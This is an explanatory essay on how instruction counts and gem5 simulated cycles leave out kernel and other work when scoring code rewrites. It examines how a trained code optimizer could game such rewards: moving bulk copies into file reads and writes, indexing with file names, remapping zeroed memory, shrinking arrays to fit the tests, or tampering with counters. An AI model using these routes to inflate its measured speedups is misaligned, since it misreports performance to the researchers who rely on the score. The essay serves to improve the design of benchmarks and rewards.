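# Costs that instruction and cycle counts leave out, and how a trained code optimizer can exploit them

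## What instruction and cycle counts measure, and what it means for work to go uncounted

Code optimization means rewriting a program to produce the same results in less time or with fewer resources. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have automated the routine parts for decades. More recently, researchers have trained large language models to make changes that compilers mostly cannot, such as replacing a slow algorithm with a fast one. To train such a model, or to pick the best of its attempts, they need a number to score each rewrite. Wall-clock time, the real time that passes while a program runs, is the obvious choice, but it varies between runs of the same program. Many groups therefore use a repeatable number instead, such as a count of executed instructions or of simulated processor cycles.

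A cost proxy is a repeatable number, such as an instruction or cycle count, that stands in for the cost of running a program. A model is a trained optimizer if its weights, or the outputs that researchers select from it, depend on how well its rewritten programs score on a cost proxy. Every cost proxy leaves out some of the work behind a program's result. This rarely matters when a person compares two versions of an ordinary number-crunching program. It matters more when training rewards a model for any change that lowers the number and still passes the tests, because the model can lower the number by moving work out of the count as well as by removing it.

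### The trouble with timing

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case against measuring performance by wall-clock time in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, which introduced the PIE ("performance-improving edits") dataset. They started from CodeNet, a public collection of programming-contest submissions, and tracked each programmer's successive C++ solutions to the same problem. They discarded solutions that failed a test or ran over the time limit, then kept pairs in which the later program was more than 10% faster than the earlier one. The dataset has 77,967 pairs for training, 2,544 for validation and 978 for testing, and no contest problem appears in more than one of these groups.

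Whether a pair belongs in such a dataset depends on a time measurement, and the times that came with CodeNet were unreliable. For one problem, Shypula and colleagues found two submissions of the same template code whose recorded times differed by a factor of 2.44. Careful timing on real hardware was also noisy. They paired each of 500 programs with an exact copy of itself and timed both with Hyperfine, a tool for precise benchmarking. The ratio should have been 1 for every pair, but the mean "speedup" was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. The 10% threshold for a real improvement is well within this variation.

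Selecting the fastest of several attempts makes this worse. Like many later groups, Shypula and colleagues drew eight rewrites from a model and kept the fastest correct one. If a model returned its input unchanged eight times, and each timing were an independent draw from the distribution above, the chance that at least one copy would land in the fastest 5% would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. A training process that rewards the fastest attempt would then often reward luck.

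*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* relabelled its data by running 42.8 million simulations in gem5, a program that simulates a processor in detail. The simulations modelled an Intel Skylake processor. Every program was compiled with the compiler's strong optimization setting, so that any gain would come on top of what the compiler already does, and was checked for correctness with a median of 104 test cases per problem in the test set. A deterministic program takes the same simulated time on every run. According to the project's LearningOpt code repository, this holds only if the program finishes before a timeout, and a slow host machine can push a borderline program past that limit.

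Researchers still use PIE's gem5 environment to test newer models than the ones its makers first tried. In *ECO*, Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) gave models written diagnoses of the bottlenecks in their input programs and measured the results in that environment. They reported a 7.81-fold speedup for GPT-o4-mini, compared with 1.99-fold with a plain prompt.

Measured speed can also influence training directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and shifts toward the ones that earn more reward, so a reward based on a cost proxy shapes the model's weights. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms of reinforcement learning on code optimization. The paper's own method reached a 7.7-fold speedup with the best of 1,024 attempts, while two standard methods ended up copying the input program.

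Timing noise is at least as much of a problem in a training run as in a benchmark. The machines that run the candidate programs may also be running the model and coordinating the training, so these tasks compete for the same processors. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, reran unchanged code under those conditions and ranked it each time against a fixed set of human solutions. Its rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. The original contest tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change the rank.

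Repeating each measurement can average out the effects of scheduling, cache contents and background processes. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, running each program from four benchmarks 30 times. Of 1,538 solutions presented in the benchmarks as the faster version, only 94 (6.11%) were significantly faster. Noise only partly explains this result, since many of the tests were too small to reveal a real difference. But one supposedly faster program only reordered some conditions, and 30 runs were enough to show that it was no faster.

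Repeating a benchmark does less to correct for differences between machines. Python Speed's *CI for performance*, a practical guide to benchmarking in the cloud, reports five runs of one benchmark on each of what were probably two different virtual machines. Times on the first machine differed by up to 1.5%. The second machine was about 5% faster on average, and more runs on either would not have closed that gap. Anyone who spreads training over a cluster, or wants another laboratory to reproduce a result, therefore has a reason to prefer a measurement that does not depend on the host.

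### Three kinds of cost proxy

The first kind is simulated cycles. A cycle is one tick of a processor's clock. A simulator such as gem5 runs a program's instructions through a software model of a processor and advances a simulated clock, which moves further when an instruction has to wait for data from memory. Because the processor is simulated, researchers can measure programs on a chip they don't own. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks: simulation is much slower than native execution, it is awkward to set up for interpreted languages such as Python, and the simulated time may not match the time on a physical chip. gem5 can run with or without a simulated operating system, and without one, a program's requests to the operating system take no simulated time.

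An instrumenting tool such as Cachegrind gives a plain instruction count. Cachegrind, part of the Valgrind suite, runs a program on a synthetic processor and inserts its own counting code among the program's instructions, including those in the libraries the program loads. In the Python Speed example, the ten runs whose times disagreed by several percent had instruction counts between 2,270,492,379 and 2,270,492,391, a spread of twelve instructions in more than two billion. The developers of SQLite, a database that runs on billions of devices, have relied mostly on this count to guide years of small optimizations. Cachegrind slows a program down a lot, but a developer needs only one run. The guide deliberately excludes software whose speed depends on something other than the processor, such as a disk.

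Hardware counters avoid most of the slowdown. Modern processors have registers that count events, such as executed instructions, while a program runs at nearly full speed. On Linux, a program can read them through the perf_event interface. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark EvalPerf on these counts and found that repeated runs differed by at most a few hundred instructions, in computations that can take billions. *COFFE* (2025) also used these counts to choose its tests. It generated 20 demanding inputs per problem, counted instructions twelve times for each, dropped the highest and lowest counts, and kept the five inputs with the highest averages. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) reports an average variation of 12% for physical time and 0.03% for instruction counts. Users can configure a counter to include or exclude the operating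 system's instructions.

Instruction counts have also served as a training reward. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored each correct program by the negative logarithm of its instruction count, then compared that score with those of the other correct programs the model had written for the same problem. The correct program with the highest instruction count earned a reward of 1.0, and the one with the lowest earned up to 2.0.

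Chambon and colleagues object that instruction counts diverge from wall-clock time, and they kept measuring real time, running programs on a separate cluster that isolates each run. Their objection covers two different faults, since a count can give a piece of work the wrong weight or leave it out altogether. Telling these faults apart requires some idea of where a program's work takes place.

### Where a program's work takes place

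Shypula and colleagues introduce PIE with a short C++ program that reads a number N, adds up the integers from 1 to N in a loop, and prints the sum. At compile time, the compiler turns the source text into machine instructions and may work out some results in advance, such as the values of expressions that involve only constants. At run time, the machine executes those instructions on actual input. The compiler does its work once, and the program may then run once or a million times.

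When someone starts the program, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program and its private memory. Most of what the process does happens in user space, an unprivileged mode in which instructions can do arithmetic and use the process's own memory but cannot access the disk, the network or another process's data. The summing loop and the library code that turns the typed digits into a number both run in user space.

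Only the kernel can fetch those digits. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, which manages files, memory and processes for all programs. To use it, a program makes a system call. It puts a code for the operation in the processor's registers, along with details such as where the data should go, and then executes a special instruction. The processor switches into privileged mode and runs the kernel's instructions. The kernel finds the input, copies it into the process's memory and switches back, and the program resumes where it left off. All of this happened on the same chip and took time, but the instructions executed between the two switches belonged to the kernel.

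A programmer reading the source might misjudge which work happens in the kernel. A call to a printing function mostly runs library code in user space, which formats the text and stores it in a buffer, even though the call looks like a request to the operating system. The library makes a system call only when the buffer fills, the program ends, or something else forces the text out. The kernel also does some work without a system call. For example, it may allocate a page of physical memory only when the program first accesses the corresponding address.

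A program can also get its answer from another process. It might start a second program and read its output, or query a database server that was already running. The second process uses its own memory, runs its own instructions in user space and makes its own system calls. A tool that measures only the first process counts none of this work, which happens while the first process waits for a reply.

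### A formula for the whole cost

These distinctions give a simple account of what a result costs:

total cost = user-space work + kernel work + work by other processes + (precomputation ÷ number of runs)

All four terms are in the same unit, such as cycles on a real processor. The first two cover the measured process. The third covers only the work that other processes do toward this program's result, whether in user space or in the kernel. Precomputation happens before the measured run, in the compiler, in a separate build step or in the making of a stored table. Dividing it by the number of runs gives each run an equal share. If a table takes 1,000 million cycles to build and saves 95 million cycles per run, the total saving exceeds the build cycles after eleven runs. A program that runs only once would use fewer cycles in total without the table.

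Uncounted work is computation that a program, as written, needs to produce its result but that adds nothing to the cost proxy. Another version of the program might get the same answer without that computation.

A typical cost proxy includes the first term. It may include the second, depending on whether the simulator models an operating system or the counter includes the kernel. It usually omits the third, and it omits the fourth almost by definition, since counting begins when the run does. Programmers often say "precompute" for work done at the start of a run, however, and the proxy does count that work. In one example from PIE, a program fills an array with every factorial (reduced modulo a large prime) up to about 100,000 and then prints one of them. The optimized version improved its score by computing only the factorial that the input called for. If the programmer had instead pasted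 the finished table into the source code as constants, the work of producing it would have fallen outside the count.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Program A reads a file once, builds an index of its records in its own memory and looks up each record there. Program B has no index and repeatedly has the kernel fetch records from the file. Neither program uses another process or any precomputation. Suppose they cost the following, in millions of cycles.

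| | User space | Kernel | Proxy (user space only) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Program B | 40 | 90 | 40 | 130 |

By the proxy, which counts only user-space cycles, B is 2.5 times as fast as A. But replacing A with B removed 60 million cycles from user space and added 80 million in the kernel, so B needs 18% more cycles in total.

A reward computed from the proxy brings the proxy's error into training. Suppose the table's figures are instruction counts, and A and B are the only two correct answers to a problem. Under the formula of Feng and colleagues, if the count covers only user space, A earns 1.0 and B earns about 1.92 (using natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 2.0. If the count covers everything, B earns 1.0 and A earns about 1.17. Training on the first reward pushes the model strongly toward programs like B. The logarithm and the cap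 help keep training stable, but they don't change which program the reward favors.

Real edits come close to these boundaries, though how often they move work across them is a separate question. Shypula and colleagues examined 120 rewrites by their best model by hand. About 26% of the changes concerned input and output, mostly a switch from C++ streams to the older C functions for reading and printing. Such changes can alter how much a program does in user space and how many system calls it makes. A further 19% were miscellaneous, including the replacement of slow functions with predefined constants. The work of computing those constants was done before the run, so a count of the run leaves it out. Most of these edits are probably real improvements, but any that are not could score just as well on a user-space count.

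### Underpriced work, skipped work and tampering

A low count can have other causes, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

Underpriced work is computation that the cost proxy counts at less than its real cost. For instance, Intel and AMD processors have an instruction that copies a block of memory of any length, and a hardware counter adds one for it whether the block holds eight bytes or eight million. The copying is not uncounted work, because the instruction is in the count, but a program that copies this way has a far lower instruction count than one that uses a loop of many simple instructions. The specialized instruction may really be faster, but the count doesn't show by how much.

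Memory access is a better-documented example. Python Speed ran one program in two modes, reading and writing an array in order and then at random positions. The orderly run took 1,700,573,867 instructions and the random run 1,700,573,877. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches and has to fetch anything missing from slower memory. In the orderly run 6.2% of data accesses missed the first cache, and in the random run 99.8% did. Python Speed's guide suggests weighting each access by where the processor finds the data: 1 for the first cache, 5 for the last one and 35 for main memory. With those weights, the published figures come to about 2.95 billion units for the orderly run and 11.95 billion for the random one, a fourfold difference that does not show up in the instruction counts.

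More accurate weights would fix that. A good simulator provides much of that accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simulated cycles to instruction counts. But no set of weights helps with work that is never counted. A simulator that ran without an operating system could model every cache perfectly and still count none of program B's kernel work. In that case, a crude counter that included kernel instructions would be closer to the truth.

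Skipped work is work that a program no longer does because the tests do not need it. In 10 of the 120 rewrites that Shypula and colleagues examined, the speedup came from shrinking the constants that set the sizes of arrays. If the problem allows inputs of up to a million items and the largest test has a thousand, an array of a thousand passes every test and avoids the work of setting up the rest. The program really does less work on the tests. All four terms of the formula may have gone down, and even a perfect count would show an improvement. The fault is in correctness, since the program may now fail on inputs that the problem permits, and the remedy is a larger test. Shypula and colleagues advise caution about these speedups and trace them to incomplete test coverage. An optimizer is supposed to drop work that no permitted input needs, as in the factorial program that stopped filling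 its whole table.

Tampering is interference with the measuring tool. A program might stop the counter before the expensive part begins, or overwrite the file in which the tool stores its result. The number then no longer measures the program. When work goes uncounted, the tool operates as designed and its figures are accurate. Some people would call both reward hacking, a term for a model's earning reward in ways its designers did not intend, but they need largely different defenses. Keeping the program away from the counter stops tampering but does not change program B's advantage.

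One change can belong to several of these groups. A rewrite might hand half of its work to the kernel, copy the rest with a single block instruction, and fail on large inputs. It helps to ask, for each piece of work, whether the program still does it and, if so, whether it adds anything to the count and whether it adds enough.

### Two hard cases

When a program sleeps for a second or waits for data from a disk, wall-clock time rises by the length of the wait, but the instruction count barely changes. By the definition above, the wait is not uncounted work, because nothing is being computed. The formula gives the same result as the proxy, since a second of sleep adds nothing to total cost except the small amount of work the kernel does to suspend and wake the process.

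The answer depends on what the program is waiting for. If another process is computing the result, that computation is uncounted work and belongs in the third term. The first process's idle time is only the effect of that work on elapsed time. Some programs wait by running a loop that repeatedly checks the time. The counts include all of this waiting, although the loop contributes nothing to the result.

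The case shows that total work and delay are separate quantities, and a person may care about either. The operator of a data center pays for processor time, while the user of a website notices the delay. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026), which describes an optimizer called Optimo, measures delay. It uses wall-clock time on the grounds that this captures input, output and other system activity as well as computation. To handle noise, it runs each program twelve times and averages the middle ten. But elapsed time can fall even when the total amount of work has gone up, for example if a program hands half its work to a second process that runs at the same time on another processor core.

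The other hard case is a change that reduces both counted and uncounted work. Many C++ contest programs end each line of output with `std::endl`, which also flushes the buffer and so usually makes one system call per line. Replacing it with an ordinary newline character lets output accumulate in the buffer, so the program makes far fewer system calls and does less work in both the user-space library and the kernel. Suppose this edit cuts program A's counted user-space cycles from 100 million to 60 million and its uncounted kernel cycles from 10 million to 2 million. The proxy shows a speedup of 1.67, but the total falls from 110 million to 62 million, a speedup of 1.77, so the proxy slightly understates the improvement.

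This program does uncounted work both before and after the edit, yet the proxy isn't misleading, so the presence of uncounted work is only a weak reason for suspicion. Whether the proxy misleads in a comparison of two versions depends on how the uncounted work changes. If it falls along with the counted work, the proxy has the right direction and may understate the gain. If it rises by less than the counted work falls, the proxy still has the right direction but overstates the gain. For example, if program B had needed 50 million kernel cycles instead of 90 million, its total would have been 90 million against A's 110 million, a true speedup of 1.22 where the proxy shows 2.5. The ranking reverses only when uncounted work rises by more than counted work falls. For program B, that happens above 70 million kernel cycles, but the proxy reads 40 million on either side of that threshold.

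## System calls that take no simulated time

Program B in the earlier table looked fast because the cost proxy left out the kernel. gem5 can leave it out too, depending on which of two modes the user picks. In full-system mode, a real operating system such as Ubuntu runs on the simulated machine, and gem5 simulates the kernel's instructions along with the program's. In syscall-emulation (SE) mode, no operating system runs on the simulated machine. The simulated processor runs the program's own instructions, and when the program makes a system call, gem5 itself does what the kernel would have done.

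SE mode is easier to set up because it needs no kernel or disk image. In a tutorial for gem5 25.1, the user starts a simulation with one command, which runs a script with the path of a compiled program and the type of processor to simulate.

### One call, step by step

When a program reads a megabyte from a file into an array, its C library puts the system call number for `read` into the `rax` register and executes the `syscall` instruction. gem5's public source code shows how the simulator handles that instruction.

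1. The simulated processor decodes the instruction. In SE mode, gem5 turns it into a fault, an event that interrupts normal execution and needs special handling. A developer's note in gem5's change history explains that this lets the system call choose where the program resumes, without the processor overwriting that choice.
2. The fault waits its turn. gem5's most detailed processor model works on many instructions at once but makes their results final in program order. The fault has to reach the front of the queue, and earlier writes to memory have to finish.
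3. The fault moves the program past the `syscall` instruction and passes control to gem5's own system-call code. The number in `rax` selects a handler, a function inside the simulator that imitates one system call.
4. The handler for `read` in gem5 finds the matching file on the host, the computer on which the simulator is running, and calls the host's own `read`. The host's kernel fills a buffer in the simulator's memory, and the handler copies that buffer into the simulated program's array.
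5. The simulator stores the number of bytes read in the simulated `rax`, and the program carries on.

In gem5's system-call module, the code that runs the handler and returns its result never advances the simulated clock. The host may spend several milliseconds fetching the data from a disk, but no simulated time passes. Copying the data into the array also takes no simulated time, because the copy skips the timed path through the simulated caches. The program's own instructions take the normal amount of simulated time when they later load the data.

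A system call does take a little simulated time in gem5's detailed processor model. After the handler finishes, gem5 waits a fixed number of cycles, then discards the later instructions that the processor had already started and fetches them again. An early version of gem5 set this delay to 13 cycles by default. With the refetching, a call might take a few dozen cycles, and it would take the same number for one byte as for a million.

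Simulated time does pass when a call has to wait, for example when a program reads from an empty pipe (a channel between processes) that another simulated thread hasn't filled yet. Blocking on the host could freeze the whole simulation, so *syscall_emul* (Potter, 2016) added a way to retry such calls later. gem5 now retries about every 100 cycles. These cycles account only for the wait and include no time for kernel work.

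A program can detect the omission by reading how much processor time the kernel has spent on its behalf. Linux provides this figure, but in SE mode the handler is hard-coded to return zero. The `nanosleep` call returns immediately instead of sleeping, so even simulated elapsed time leaves out the wait.

The same issue arises in any simulator that emulates system calls. SimEng, from the University of Bristol, also handles Linux calls itself and runs no kernel on its simulated processor. It has no kernel instructions to time, so it can count time for kernel work only if its developers add a rule for it.

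### The developers' warning

This behavior is intended and documented. *The gem5 Simulator* (Lowe-Power, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020), the developers' own account of the tool, states that SE mode does not model how long device accesses, TLB misses, system calls and many other system-level events take. It advises researchers to use caution and to make sure that leaving these effects out will not change their results.

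A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using a table that the kernel maintains. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) is a small cache of recent translations. When the translation it needs is missing, the processor has to walk through the table, as the blog post *Gem5 X86 Tlb* describes, and that takes several more memory accesses. SE mode supplies the translation without counting the time for the walk, so a program that jumps around a very large array looks faster than it should. The simulator still counts each of the program's own accesses, so only part of the time is left out.

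Device accesses include reads from a disk or a network card. In SE mode these happen on the host, outside simulated time.

The warning matters more for code optimization than for gem5's main use. Computer architects usually run one program on several simulated processors to see which design is better. The program makes much the same system calls each time, so the simulator omits similar work in every run, which often does little harm to the comparison. In code optimization, the processor stays fixed and the program changes, so the simulator can omit a different amount of work for each rewrite. An architect can check one benchmark and rely on the result, but someone training an optimizer would have to check every program the model might write.

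### What full-system mode does instead

In full-system mode, the `syscall` instruction transfers control to the simulated kernel, much as it would on a physical chip. The kernel's instructions then go through the same simulated pipeline and caches as the program's and, as on real hardware, evict some of the program's data from the caches. If the kernel needs a disk, it uses a simulated one, and simulated time passes during the wait.

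The same difference applies to page faults, which occur when a program touches a page that has no physical memory behind it yet. According to the question-and-answer post *Squashing Instructions after Page Table Fault* (2023), the simulated processor in full-system mode transfers control to the operating system's fault handler and then re-executes the interrupted instruction. In SE mode, gem5 repairs the page table itself without running any kernel code.

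A full-system simulation boots Linux before gem5 loads the script that starts the program, so the researcher also has to exclude the boot from the measurement. Full-system mode accounts for the kernel term of the cost formula, but its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated processor and devices match real ones. It also takes far more computation, which matters when training requires millions of scores.

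### Which work can move into a call

In SE mode, any job the kernel does for a program takes a small, fixed amount of simulated time, however large the job. The kernel mostly moves, stores and finds data, so the gap between simulated and real time is widest for that kind of work.

Bulk copying is the simplest case. Suppose a program needs to copy a one-megabyte block (1,048,576 bytes). With 32-byte stores, this takes 32,768 stores, or at least 32,768 cycles at one store per cycle. The program could instead write the block to a temporary file and read it back into the new location. At an assumed 50 cycles per call, those two calls would take 100 simulated cycles, over 99% fewer. On a real machine, the kernel would copy the block into its own memory and then out again, doubling the data movement.

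Reading and writing files works the same way. A program can keep a large table in a file and read one record at a time by its position, as program B in the earlier table does. Each read takes the same few dozen cycles, while a lookup in the program's own memory might miss every cache and take hundreds. A program can also use the file system as an index by storing keys as file names and checking whether a given name exists. gem5 has handlers for all the calls this needs, and the host does the searching.

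Zeroed memory is the hardest case to notice. Linux guarantees that newly mapped memory contains only zeros, so that one process cannot read what another left behind. Suppose a program needs a clean one-megabyte array for each of 100 rounds. Clearing the old array takes 32,768 stores per round, or about 3.3 million in all. If the program maps a new region each round instead, the simulated count no longer includes those stores. A real kernel would normally clear the same number of bytes and also handle a page fault each time the program first touched a page, which comes to 25,600 faults with the usual 4,096-byte pages. A programmer might well make this edit in good faith, because requesting zeroed memory is often sensible.

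A program that spends most of its time on arithmetic has little work that an optimizer can shift into system calls, because the kernel has no call for sorting an array or multiplying matrices. Contest programs like those in PIE mostly do computation on fairly small inputs, so an optimizer can gain less this way than it could on a program that moves large amounts of data.

### Calls that gem5 does not implement

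The x86-64 table in gem5 lists roughly 360 system calls, but only about 130 have handlers. According to gem5's source, a call without a handler stops the simulation with a fatal error. A rewrite that makes such a call would presumably fail its tests and earn no reward.

Several calls that SE mode doesn't support would have been ideal for moving work out of the count. `sendfile`, `splice` and `copy_file_range` move data between files or pipes without bringing it into the program's memory. `process_vm_readv` copies memory directly from another process. The `io_uring` calls let a program queue many file operations and submit them to the kernel together.

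This narrows the gap less than the length of the list suggests. gem5 has handlers for ordinary `read` and `write` and for their variants that work at a chosen position in a file, and the copying trick above needs only these calls. Memory mapping also works, except that gem5 does not write changes made in a shared mapping back to the file. A few calls have handlers that only report success. One is `madvise`, which a program uses to tell the kernel how it plans to use some memory, so an edit that improves performance through such advice gains nothing in gem5.

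### No credit for removing calls

SE mode adds almost no simulated time for a system call, so avoiding one barely reduces the simulated time. Good programmers try to avoid system calls, so SE mode also undervalues honest improvements.

A hand review of 120 PIE rewrites by Shypula and colleagues gives some idea of how often this might matter. Changes to input and output, the part of a program that deals with the kernel most, made up 26.02% of the changes they counted. The rest were algorithmic changes (34.15%), changes to data structures (21.14%) and miscellaneous changes (18.70%). These percentages fit counts of 32, 42, 26 and 23 out of 123 changes, which suggests that a few programs had more than one.

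Replacing C++ streams with the older C functions, the usual input and output edit, avoids running a lot of library code in user space, and every proxy discussed so far counts that saving. The edit can also remove system calls. By default, a C++ program flushes waiting output before it reads more input, so one that alternates between reading questions and printing answers can make one `write` call per answer. The C functions let output build up when it goes to a file. The review does not separate the two savings, so the share that SE mode would miss is unknown.

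A worked example shows how large that share could be. A program prints 100,000 lines of seven bytes each to a file. One version ends each line with `std::endl` and so makes 100,000 `write` calls. The other uses a plain newline. gem5 gives every file a preferred block size of 8,192 bytes, and with a buffer of that size the 700,000 bytes need 86 calls. Suppose that formatting the text takes 20 million cycles in both versions, and that each flush adds 50 cycles of library code. Suppose also that SE mode's fixed charge is 50 cycles per call, and that a real kernel needs 1,000. In millions of cycles:

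| | User space | SE-mode charge for calls | Real kernel work | SE-mode total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flush every line | 25 | 5 | 100 | 30 | 125 |
| Buffer the output | 20 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 20.0 | 20.1 |

The real speedup is about 6.2, but SE mode reports 1.5. SE mode still ranks the two versions correctly, but a model trained on this score would learn that buffering is a minor improvement.

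In a larger program, the optimizer might not learn even that. If both versions also did 100 million cycles of other user-space work, SE mode would report 130 million cycles for the original and 120 million for the better version, which is about 8% faster. A filter like PIE's 10% threshold would discard this pair if it relied on SE-mode times, even though the real totals are 225 million and 120.1 million cycles, a speedup of almost 1.9 times.

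The example sends its output to a file because gem5 is inconsistent about whether standard output is a terminal. Many C libraries flush terminal output at every newline. According to a comment in gem5's source, the simulator always reports that output is not a terminal, to keep results repeatable. But another handler in the same file reports the simulator's own standard output as a character device, as a terminal would be. Depending on the library, a program that never asks for a flush might still make one system call per line.

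Frequent flushing can slow the simulation in a way that simulated cycles do not measure. After each successful `write`, gem5 instructs the host to force the data out to storage. 100,000 calls on a real file could make the simulation very slow, and a benchmark that stops slow simulations might reject the program. The slowdown would depend on the host's disk, which is the kind of variation that simulation was meant to remove.

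### Which mode PIE used

Shypula and colleagues call gem5 a "full system simulator" in the paper that introduced PIE, but that doesn't establish which mode they ran it in. Lowe-Power and colleagues describe gem5 as a whole the same way, in a paper that presents both modes.

In the project's README, Shypula and colleagues describe a packaged environment that contains gem5 and an interface that accepts a program and returns its results. They do not name the mode there either, so the published descriptions leave the question open.

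Indirect evidence suggests that PIE used SE mode. PIE needed millions of simulations of short, self-contained programs that read and print text, and SE mode handles such programs with the least setup. The number of runs isn't conclusive, though, because gem5 can boot a simulated machine once, save its state, and start later runs from there.

Anyone with the packaged environment could find out whether it uses SE mode or a simulated Linux kernel by submitting a program that makes 100,000 `write` calls and then reads how much time the kernel has spent on it. SE mode would return zero, and a simulated Linux kernel should return something larger. The program could also check the date, because SE mode keeps runs repeatable by always starting its clock in September 2001, exactly one billion seconds after the beginning of 1970.

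If PIE did use SE mode, its reported speedups for input and output edits mainly reflect savings in user space and probably understate the real gains. The same would be true of later results from that environment, including those of Kim and colleagues. An optimizer trained against PIE's simulated times could then lower those times by moving data through the kernel, whether or not any model has done so.

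## Kernel work that user-space counting leaves out

In gem5's syscall-emulation mode, the simulated machine never does the kernel's work, so there is none to count. On a real processor, the kernel takes time, executes instructions and competes with the program for cache space. Many instruction counts still leave this work out because the measuring tool uses user-only counting, which covers only what the program does in user space.

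Counting only user-space instructions can miss most of the work involved in running a short program. In one test on Linux, a C program that only returned zero executed 119,569 instructions in user space, almost all of them start-up code from the C library and the loader. An assembly-language version that skipped the library executed 4. The C program executed about 30,000 times as many instructions but took less than three times as long, 0.57 milliseconds against 0.20. In both cases the kernel had to create a process, load the program and clean up afterwards, and neither count included that work.

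### How Linux filters the count

Each hardware counter has control bits that select the privilege levels at which it counts. On Intel and AMD chips, one bit turns on counting for user space and another for the kernel. With only the user-space bit set, the counter stops when the program makes a system call and resumes when the kernel returns.

A program requests a counter from Linux through the `perf_event_open` system call. One of the call's settings is `exclude_kernel`, which the manual page published by Arch Linux describes as "don't count kernel". The command-line tool perf offers the same choice through a suffix on the event name. `instructions:u` counts instructions in user space, `instructions:k` counts those in the kernel, and plain `instructions` counts both.

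Perf counts both user-space and kernel work if the user has permission. A system setting called `perf_event_paranoid` controls who may observe the kernel, and according to the guide *Perf Paranoid*, the default since Linux 4.6 allows ordinary users to measure only user space. Under that default, perf falls back to a user-only count and adds `:u` to the event name in its output. The same command can therefore measure different things on two machines, and a script that saves only the number drops the `:u`, the only sign of the difference. Libraries can also exclude kernel work without making this clear. Google's Benchmark library for C++ once set `exclude_kernel` on every counter, so a developer who asked for kernel instructions got the user-space count instead.

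Murray (2019) notes in *Perf Event Attributes*, part of the kernel documentation for Arm processors, that a counter inside a virtual machine never includes the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer. Someone who rents cloud machines and turns off every exclusion flag would still miss whatever the hypervisor does for the program.

### Why Valgrind can't see the kernel

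Cachegrind has no such flag, and neither does Callgrind, a related Valgrind tool that also records which functions call which. Both tools count only through code they insert into the program. When the program makes a system call, Valgrind passes it to the real kernel, which has no inserted code, so counting stops until the call returns. Callgrind can record the number of system calls and the time they take, but it keeps these separate from the instruction count.

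Cachegrind also simulates the caches as if only the program used them, so even a score that penalizes cache misses leaves out the misses that occur after a real kernel call evicts the program's data.

CodSpeed, a service that runs a software project's benchmarks each time a developer proposes a change, computes such a score. CodSpeed's *CPU Simulation Instrument* runs each benchmark once and estimates its cycles as follows:

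cycles ≈ instructions + (L1 misses × cost of reaching the L2 or L3 cache) + (last-level misses × cost of reaching main memory)

An L1 miss, where the data is not in the first cache, takes 10 to 40 cycles. A last-level miss, where no cache has the data, takes 100 or more. CodSpeed divides the total cycle count by a fixed processor frequency to get a time and reports the inverse as the benchmark's speed. Suppose a benchmark executes 30 million instructions, with 100,000 L1 misses at 20 cycles each and 10,000 last-level misses at 100 cycles each. The estimate is 33 million cycles, or 11 milliseconds at 3 GHz. The estimate stays at 11 milliseconds even if the kernel spends another 20 milliseconds on the benchmark's system calls.

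CodSpeed documents this exclusion, explaining that system load, network delays and disk performance make system calls "the most inconsistent part of a program's execution time". The service still records the real time spent in system calls and displays it in a separate trace view. CodSpeed recommends wall-clock measurement for code that relies heavily on such calls, and it plans to emulate them. The trace can help a developer who suspects a problem, but it has no effect on a training process that uses only the measured speed.

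### What EvalPerf and COFFE count

It is harder to tell whether the code-efficiency benchmarks count kernel work. Liu and colleagues do not specify in the main text of the EvalPerf paper whether their hardware counters include it. *COFFE* measures with the *Cirron* library, which reports instructions, branch misses and page faults for a block of Python or Ruby code. Cirron's README does not specify whether the instruction count includes kernel work either. EvalPerf may well use *Cirron* too, since its developers keep their own copy of it.

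The indirect evidence on whether the counts include kernel work is mixed. The setup instructions in EvalPlus' *Evaluating LLMs for Efficient Code Generation* have users set `perf_event_paranoid` to 0, which permits kernel counting. A user-only count would not need so low a setting, but the setting may only be meant to get around the stricter default on some Linux distributions, which blocks ordinary users from all counters. Cirron's examples run Python with administrator rights, which could be for either reason. *Counting CPU Instructions in Python*, the blog post that introduced Cirron, compares it with perf's `instructions:u`, which may weakly suggest a user-space count.

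A short test would show whether either benchmark counts kernel work. If a Python function reads a megabyte from `/dev/urandom`, the kernel executes millions of instructions to generate the random bytes, while the function itself needs only a few thousand.

Whether the count includes kernel work probably matters little for most of the existing problems. EvalPerf's tasks and 398 of *COFFE*'s problems require a function that takes arguments and returns a value. The other 358 problems in *COFFE* require complete programs that read standard input. *COFFE* also removed reference solutions that used file operations, along with five whole problems from one source, to protect the test machines. These choices keep kernel work low in the reference solutions. A model's solution could still do more of it, for example by repeatedly requesting memory.

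*COFFE* justifies its use of instruction counts with a textbook equation in which processor time equals the number of instructions times the average cycles per instruction times the length of a cycle. It treats the last two as properties of the machine. But the average cycles per instruction also depends on the program, as the orderly and random array accesses in the earlier Python Speed example showed. And if the instruction count covers only user space, the equation gives only user-space time.

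Instruction count still correlated very strongly with execution time, at 1.00 for both sources of function-level problems and 0.99 and 0.96 for the two sources of complete programs. Input handling might explain part of the small drop, but complete programs also differ from single functions in other ways. These figures come from reference solutions that nobody had tuned to the count, so they show that the count tracks time for ordinary programs. An optimizer trained on the count might write unusual programs for which the correlation is weaker.

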